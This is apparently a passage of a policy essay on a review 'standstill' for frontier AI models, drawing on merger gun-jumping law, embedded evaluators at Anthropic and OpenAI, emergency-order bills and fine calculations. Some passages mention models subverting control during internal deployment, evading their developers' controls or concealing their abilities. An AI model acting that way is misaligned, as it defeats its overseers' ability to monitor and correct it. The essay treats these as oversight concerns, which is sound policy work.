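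METR had such access in the autumn, when staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They accepted no payment. A reviewer who wanted to know whether 5,000 people had started coding with a new model would ask for much the same data.

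Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic on an important point. Anthropic had shared a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a reviewer with a duty of confidentiality.

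### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the four organisations' access depends on the assessment and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

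Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to a standstill. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to study whether models try to subvert control during internal deployment. To do this, they need to know where the company uses its models. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a department had been coding with an unapproved model, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

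Such a conversation might not happen. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

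Transluce has agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can request redactions and that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. A filed model would normally be internal-only until approved, so the ban on publishing would apply throughout the review. The complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

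Neither arrangement appears to create a duty to report a breach to a public authority. Under Transluce's terms, which mention no such authority, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. Press accounts of Anthropic's terms mention no such duty. Amodei pledged in September that embedded evaluators would "report incidents", but the passage did not specify to whom.

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for public regulators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic announced its terms, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism. Addressing the rest would require a law that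 guarantees evaluators' access and makes them report to the reviewer. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### How merger authorities find early implementation

Merger authorities rely heavily on the companies' own documents. In the United States, the parties must submit some of the papers their executives used to evaluate the deal, and a second request can bring in thousands of emails. An email in which a buyer approves the target's prices is strong evidence that the buyer took control early.

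Complaints can also alert authorities. An anonymous complainant told the European Commission about Canon's two-step purchase. Authorities can also inspect companies. The Merger Regulation lets Commission officials enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. French officials used unannounced inspections in 2015 to investigate the Altice group and later found that it had implemented two other takeovers early.

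Internal documents would carry over best to AI. Project plans, requests for accounts and messages between teams would show whether staff relied on the filed model for ordinary work. But these documents would be harder to verify than in a merger, where the buyer and its target each keep a copy of their correspondence and an authority can compare the two. A developer holds every record of its internal use, and only the 50 API customers would have a second set of records.

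Complaints from competitors and customers would help detect early API access and public release, but would hardly help detect internal use. Inspections could cover all four acts if the inspectors brought people who understood the developer's systems. The inspectors would still need to know which company to visit and roughly what to look for.

### Signs that a reviewer should look for

Most signs of early use have possible innocent explanations, so a reviewer should treat them as reasons to ask questions:

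| Sign during the review | What it may indicate | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff use the previous model much less | (a) Coding with the filed model | An outage, or a move to another approved model |
| Use of the filed model peaks in office hours and goes well beyond the testing plan | (a) Coding with the filed model | Testers found a fault and needed more tests |
| Large new text files appear where the successor's team can read them | (b) Training data | An approved model wrote them |
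| The successor's training starts weeks ahead of schedule | (b) Training data | New servers arrived early |
| Invoices or free credits refer to the filed model | (c) API access | Advance payment for access that starts on approval |
| A customer's product suddenly handles much harder tasks | (c) API access | The customer changed supplier |
| Users describe unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's app | (d) Public release | A test of different settings for an approved model |

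Several signs together are much stronger evidence of early use than one. Suppose staff generated 5 billion words per working day with the previous model before the filing but only 1 billion by day 10, while the company kept adding code at the same rate. Either its programmers started writing much more code by hand or they are using another model. If the access log for the filed model shows only 40 testers, the reviewer should check whether the log is accurate.

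### Trade secrets and the security of logs

Developers have good reasons to worry about handing over records, because requests to a coding model contain the company's own code and a list of training data would help competitors. Kwon and Casper accept that leaks, security breaches and public records laws create risks, but they point out that banking, nuclear power and medicine have ways to let officials verify facts without publishing them.

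Attackers can target evaluators and reviewers too. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A government office that stored the complete logs of every frontier developer would be far more attractive to spies.

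The reviewer can usually do without the text of users' requests, which is the most sensitive part of the usage records. To find out whether 5,000 people used the model, it needs only account names, times and amounts of computing. When it does need the text, for example to check whether a supposed test was really product work, an inspector can read a sample on the developer's premises.

A developer that keeps its own logs can alter them. To guard against this, the developer could send the reviewer a daily *hash* of each log, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone edits the file. The reviewer can't learn anything useful about the log's contents from the code. If an inspector later hashes the stored log and gets a different code, somebody has changed the log. A matching code does not prove that the log was complete when it was hashed, so the reviewer still needs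 employees and evaluators who can contradict the log.

The following text would add these sources of evidence to the draft clause:

The filing must include a list of all current uses of the model, its copies and its outputs, certified by a senior executive under penalty of perjury. The developer must correct the list within two days of any change and show it to its staff. From the end of training until two years after the decision, the developer must also keep records of the model's use. These must show who used the model, when, with what permissions and how much computing, where the outputs went, and what data the developer used to train any successor. The developer must send the reviewer a daily hash of these records. The reviewer may inspect the records and premises and question staff, and must keep trade secrets confidential. Employees, former employees, contractors and customers may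 report a suspected breach directly to the reviewer, and nobody may punish them for doing so. An outside evaluator who finds evidence of a breach must tell the reviewer within 24 hours. No contract may prevent or delay such a report.

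## Stopping, penalising and undoing early use

Suppose that on day 20 an inspector discovers that the developer's 5,000 programmers have been coding with the filed model since day 0. The reviewer can't wait until day 60 to act, because the programmers are adding more of the model's code to the company's products every day. It needs an *interim order*, which stops or limits an activity until a final decision.

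### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

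The Secretary could limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels of access. In the running example, an order could close the API but leave the testers' accounts open, much as a partial clinical hold stops only part of a trial. An order could also apply only while a specified safeguard is missing.

The order would still apply if the developer fine-tuned the model or merged it with another. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it would also cover any model that is developed after the developer receives the order and is trained "in substantial part" on the first model's outputs. The order would bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knows about it and helps to break it, so the developer could not avoid it by handing the model to a sister company.

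The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to wait. It would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before the first renewal, more than twice as long as the 60-day review.

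Each order would have to state what would end it. Members of the House had to ask for that information about the export order of June 2026. The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with each day counted as a separate violation, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

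### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) gives the threshold for blocking a model as a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

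These are the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so the reported list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons.

The main difference is that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court to order it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

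*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but with protection against abuse of a substantial power. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government can never use that power. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's limits on state law and is open to changing the threshold.

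For a small early release, stopping it before holding a hearing seems better. If a court took 10 days to decide, leaving the model available to 5 million people would add 50 million person-days of use, or about 50 serious failures at the earlier illustrative rate of one per million person-days. A mistaken order would return the same people to the previous model for 10 days. The case for holding the hearing first is stronger once hospitals or power companies rely on the model, because a sudden stop could also cause serious harm.

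Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set lower thresholds. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Possible triggers include conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and attempts by a model to conceal its abilities. Companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down their models, which any stop order depends on.

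### Why an emergency power is not a standstill

Under these bills, an official must identify a danger before stopping a model. On day 0 of the running case, the reviewer has tested nothing and has no evidence of danger, so all four acts could go ahead. The training data might never qualify for an emergency order, because writing worked solutions to mathematics problems does not threaten 50 lives, even if the solutions pass a fault on to the successor.

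Under a standstill, the reviewer only has to prove that the forbidden use took place, which an access log might show within hours. Similarly, Article 8(5)(a) of the EU's Merger Regulation allows the European Commission to impose interim measures when companies have implemented a deal before its decision, whether or not the deal later turns out to be harmless.

Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A reviewer enforces a standstill on a different ground, that the review is unfinished. But if a standstill order also mentioned an alarming test result, the developer could argue that the order was unenforceable. The bill exempts laws that expressly refer to section 8, so a standstill law should include that reference.

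### Illumina, Grail and the fine that disappeared

The Commission used Article 8(5)(a) against Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing technology. In September 2020 Illumina announced it would buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover, so the deal fell below the thresholds for merger review in the EU and its member states, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). After a complaint, the Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal to it anyway. France did, and five other countries joined.

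The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) records that the Commission accepted the case in April 2021, opened an in-depth investigation in July, and was still investigating on 18 August when Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase.

On 29 October the Commission ordered Illumina and Grail to stay separate. They could share almost no confidential business information, Illumina had to keep Grail viable, and Grail had to prepare for a possible sale. The Commission prohibited the deal in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina about €432 million for closing the deal early, and that October it ordered Illumina to dispose of Grail.

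The European Commission's €432 million gun-jumping fine on Illumina was the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). Grail paid a symbolic €1,000, the Commission's first such fine on a target company. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission objected that Illumina had weighed a possible fine against the $300 million break-up fee it risked paying if the deal failed. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Issues Record-Breaking EUR 432 Million Gun Jumping Fine on Illumina* adds that Illumina also appeared to have considered the commercial advantages of closing, even if the Commission later prohibited the deal. Illumina had set aside $453 million for a fine, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

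Illumina turned Grail into a separate listed company on 24 June 2024, keeping 14.5% of the shares. Ten weeks later, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have accepted the case, because national authorities cannot refer a deal that their own law does not allow them to review. The Commission withdrew the fine and its other decisions three days after the ruling.

Jurisdiction could cause the same problem in AI. Suppose the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the reviewer orders a developer to hold back a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25. A court might annul the order and every penalty based on it. The Court of Justice described thresholds as an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty. A legislature that wants to reach smaller models should expressly empower the reviewer to call them in for review, and the standstill for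 such a model should begin only when the developer receives notice.

The Commission was also slow to separate the companies, issuing its order 72 days after Illumina completed the purchase. If an AI reviewer took that long to act, a 60-day review would already have ended.

### Smaller fines and surrendered profits

Before Illumina, the record gun-jumping fine was €124.5 million, which the Commission imposed on Altice in 2018 for its early influence over PT Portugal. Cisnal de Ugarte and Fleischer (2023), in *EU Illumina-Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach*, put this at about 1% of Altice's global revenue. The Commission fined Canon €28 million for its two-step purchase.

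American penalties are much smaller. XCL, Verdun and EP Energy paid a record $5.68 million in total, about 0.4% of the price of their $1.4 billion deal. The legal maximum for each day of a violation was $53,088 after the January 2025 inflation adjustment. Sixty days at that rate is about $3.2 million, less than the developer in the running case might earn from the filed model in one day after release.

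In a 2014 settlement, the Justice Department recovered illegal profits as well as civil penalties. Flakeboard, a maker of wood panels, had agreed to buy three mills from its competitor SierraPine. During the review, the companies closed one of the mills, in Springfield, Oregon, and moved its customers to Flakeboard. They abandoned the deal before the settlement. The penalties came to $3.8 million, and Flakeboard gave up another $1.15 million in profits.

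Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney explain that the department took the profits partly because reopening the mill was impractical. It had been closed for months, and nearly all its employees had left or lost their jobs. When a regulator reviewing an AI system similarly can't restore the position before the breach, taking the gain is the next best remedy.

However, the notice in the Federal Register (2014) bases the surrender of profits on the Sherman Act, which bans certain agreements between competitors, not on the law that makes merging companies wait. An AI developer that uses its own model early has made no agreement with a competitor. A standstill law should therefore include its own requirement to surrender gains from early use.

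The settlement also rewarded cooperation. Akin Gump's *Antitrust-Related Recent Developments* reports that each side paid $1.9 million instead of the maximum $3.568 million because both had helped the investigation and volunteered evidence. A standstill could offer a similar discount to a developer that discovers a product team using the filed model and reports the use before an inspector arrives. The discount would be especially valuable for early use that the reviewer would probably never find alone.

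### When a penalty deters

The earlier calculation of expected penalties follows a general rule. If a company gains G from a breach and has a chance p of being caught and paying a penalty F, it will comply on purely financial grounds when pF is greater than G.

Even certain detection may not deter a company if a court could cancel the fine. Illumina announced its purchase publicly, so the Commission was certain to find out. Its fine was worth about $480 million, according to Cisnal de Ugarte and Fleischer. If Illumina had given the fine a 50% chance of surviving in court, the expected cost would have been $240 million, less than the $300 million break-up fee. The 50% figure is only illustrative, but the eventual ruling shows that hoping for a successful appeal was not foolish.

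In the running case, secretly using the filed model for coding is worth $1 million a day to the developer, or $60 million over the review. The FRONTIER Act would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for breaking their duties on outside assessment. If the same maximum applied to breaches of the standstill, the fine for the whole review would be at most $60 million, which would only cancel the developer's gain even if detection were certain. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine would be at most $12 million.

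Unlike the fixed penalty in the earlier calculation, a daily penalty grows with each day of early use, as the gain does, so a longer review does not make the breach more attractive. To deter coding worth $1 million a day at a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $5 million a day.

Except for those in the merger rules, the rates in the table come from bills that Congress has not passed, and none was written for a standstill.

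| Penalty rule applied to 60 days of secret coding | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter a $60 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US merger law, $53,088 a day | $3.2 million | Cannot deter it |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of assessment duties, $1 million a day | $60 million | Cannot deter it |
| EU merger law, 10% of annual revenue of $5 billion | $500 million | More than 12% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order, $10 million a day | $600 million | More than 10% |
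| AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day | $1.2 billion | More than 5% |

The FRONTIER Act can treat a developer as "very large" if its revenue is above $5 billion, so a 10% fine on the biggest laboratories could be much higher than $500 million. Anthropic's June framework also proposed civil penalties tied to global annual revenue that rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

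A law that sets a daily penalty also needs to define what counts as one violation. If it counts one violation per day, the developer pays the same for starting one forbidden use as for starting all four. If it counts one per user per day, 5,000 programmers over 60 days would add up to 300,000 violations, and at up to $1 million each, the maximum penalty would be an absurd $300 billion. Counting each of the four forbidden uses separately gives the developer a reason to stop after the first.

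Fines are least useful against the training data. Suppose the data lets the developer release the system's successor 30 days sooner, and each day is worth $5 million, for a total gain of $150 million. A $500 million fine would deter this only if the chance of detection exceeded 30%, which is unlikely when five engineers do the work and nothing leaves the company. At a 5% chance, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion.

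Suppose the developer would also lose the successor, and that training it again would cost $1 billion. The total loss would be $1.5 billion, and a chance of detection above 10% would be enough to deter it. Undoing the breach therefore also helps deter it. Personal liability may help too, because executives would serve any prison sentences themselves, while shareholders pay the company's fines.

### What an order can reverse

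Closing accounts is the easy part. Anthropic shut off two models for all their users within hours in June 2026. The reviewer then has to deal with what people and software obtained while the accounts were open:

| Result of early use | Can the developer undo it? | What the reviewer can order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open accounts | Yes | Close them and cancel passwords and keys |
| Requests and ratings gathered from early users | Mostly, if it stored them separately | Delete them, or keep them out of training |
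| Customers' dependence | Partly, over time | Move customers back to an approved model by a set date |
| A successor trained on the filed model's outputs | Only by retraining | Stop its training and return to an earlier version |
| Leaked weights | No | Secure the remaining copies and warn those at risk |

Five million early users would show the developer which tasks they want done and which answers they dislike, and the developer could train the successor on that data even after closing their accounts. Deleting the data removes most of this advantage, although engineers will remember the main lessons.

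Customers may need time to stop using the model. If one of the 50 companies has put it into a service that helps nurses check prescriptions, switching it off suddenly could hurt patients. The reviewer could allow that company a week to return to its previous supplier, with no new users in the meantime. Similarly, the FDA lets some patients stay on a drug during a clinical hold when stopping it would put them at risk. The developer should not earn anything from this week.

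Retraining is practical if the developer has kept *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Suppose the successor's training began using the filed model's text on day 20, and the reviewer finds out on day 50. The developer can return to a checkpoint from day 19 and continue without the text, losing about a month of training. If it has deleted its early checkpoints, it may have to start from the beginning. An interim order should therefore require the developer to preserve the checkpoints and the records of what went into training.

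Because no order can recall leaked weights, the reviewer's most useful step may be to warn maintainers of vulnerable software immediately, so they can start fixing it before attackers learn to use the model.

The European Commission's final order on Grail offers a useful way to supervise this work. Illumina could choose how to dispose of Grail, but the Commission had to approve the terms, and the order provided for a monitoring trustee. An AI developer knows its systems best, so it could likewise propose its own plan for removing the filed model's outputs. An outside evaluator could check whether the developer carried out the plan.

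### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models built with wrongly obtained data. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the wrongly kept photos, the face data it had taken without consent, and the models it had developed with users' photos.

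In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight. The government alleged that it collected information from children under 13 without properly informing parents and getting their consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the information, along with any models or algorithms developed from it.

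Without the second part of these orders, a company could delete the original photos and keep a model that had already learned from them. Similarly, in the running case, if the reviewer ordered the developer to delete 50 million words of worked solutions but let it keep the successor, the developer would keep nearly all their benefit.

### Could deletion reach the successor?

The FTC's existing power is a weak basis for making a developer delete a successor trained with an unapproved model. The agency mainly acts against unfair or deceptive practices and breaches of particular laws, such as the children's privacy law in the Kurbo case. The filed model's outputs belong to the developer, and it deceived nobody to get them. The developer might have deceived the public if it had promised not to use the model early, but a law should not depend on such a promise. Both companies also settled, so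 no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete their models.

A standstill law could provide the missing basis by making the early production of training data illegal and naming deletion as a remedy. It is harder to decide how much of the successor's training must depend on that data for the remedy to cover the successor. The FTC's orders covered models that companies had developed even partly with the data at issue, while the FRONTIER Act would require a "substantial part".

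The running case would probably fail the stricter test if the data were measured by volume. If the successor trains on 10 trillion words, the filed model's 50 million words make up 0.0005% of them. But a small set of excellent examples can matter far more than its share suggests. A better test would be whether the data noticeably changed what the successor can do or how it behaves. The developer has the models and records needed to check this, so it should have to prove that the effect was negligible.

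The FRONTIER Act has another gap, because an order would automatically cover only those related models "developed after service of the order". If the developer finished training the successor on day 40 and received the order on day 50, this provision would not cover the successor. The Secretary could still name it in the order, but only if they knew it existed. A standstill should cover every model trained on the outputs since the first forbidden use.

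Deletion must also have a limit, because models often learn from text that earlier models wrote. If the law covered every later generation, one breach could make a company's models illegal for years. It could also affect innocent companies that had collected the text from public websites. Deletion should apply only to the developer and those who knowingly helped it. The reviewer could check later generations for the original fault instead of assuming that they had inherited it.

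The remedy should also depend on the outcome of the review. If the reviewer finds a dangerous fault in the filed model, the successor may have learned it, so going back to an earlier checkpoint protects the public. If the reviewer approves the filed model, destroying a billion-dollar successor would only punish the developer. The developer should still lose its head start, for example by having to hold back the successor for as many days as the early data saved. It should also pay the fine, because it took the risk before knowing whether the model would be approved.

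### A clause on breaches

The following text would add these powers to the draft clause:

If the reviewer has good evidence of a forbidden use, it may order the developer to stop at once, without having to show that the use is dangerous. The order ends after ten days unless a court confirms that a breach probably occurred. While the order applies, the developer must preserve all records and checkpoints, and may not train or use any model that has learned from the outputs. The reviewer may allow customers a short period to change supplier if a sudden stop would endanger people. The developer must pay up to $10 million for each day of each forbidden use, up to a total of 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, and must also surrender its gains. A court may reduce the penalty if the developer reported the breach before the reviewer discovered it. Anyone who wilfully breaks a stop order commits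 a crime. If the reviewer refuses the model, the developer must delete the outputs and return any model trained on them to a checkpoint from before that training, or delete the model if none exists. It may keep the model if it proves that the outputs had no more than a negligible effect. If the reviewer approves the filed model, the developer may keep the later model but must delay its use and release by as much time as the early use saved.

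The ten-day limit gives the developer a court hearing much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would. The court can also decide faster than under Anthropic's draft, because it only has to judge whether the developer used the model, not whether the model might kill 50 people. In the running case, an inspector who found the coding on day 20 could have the accounts closed that evening, and a court would check the evidence by day 30. If the coding had been worth $20 million by then, the developer would have to surrender it and could owe up to $200 million more.
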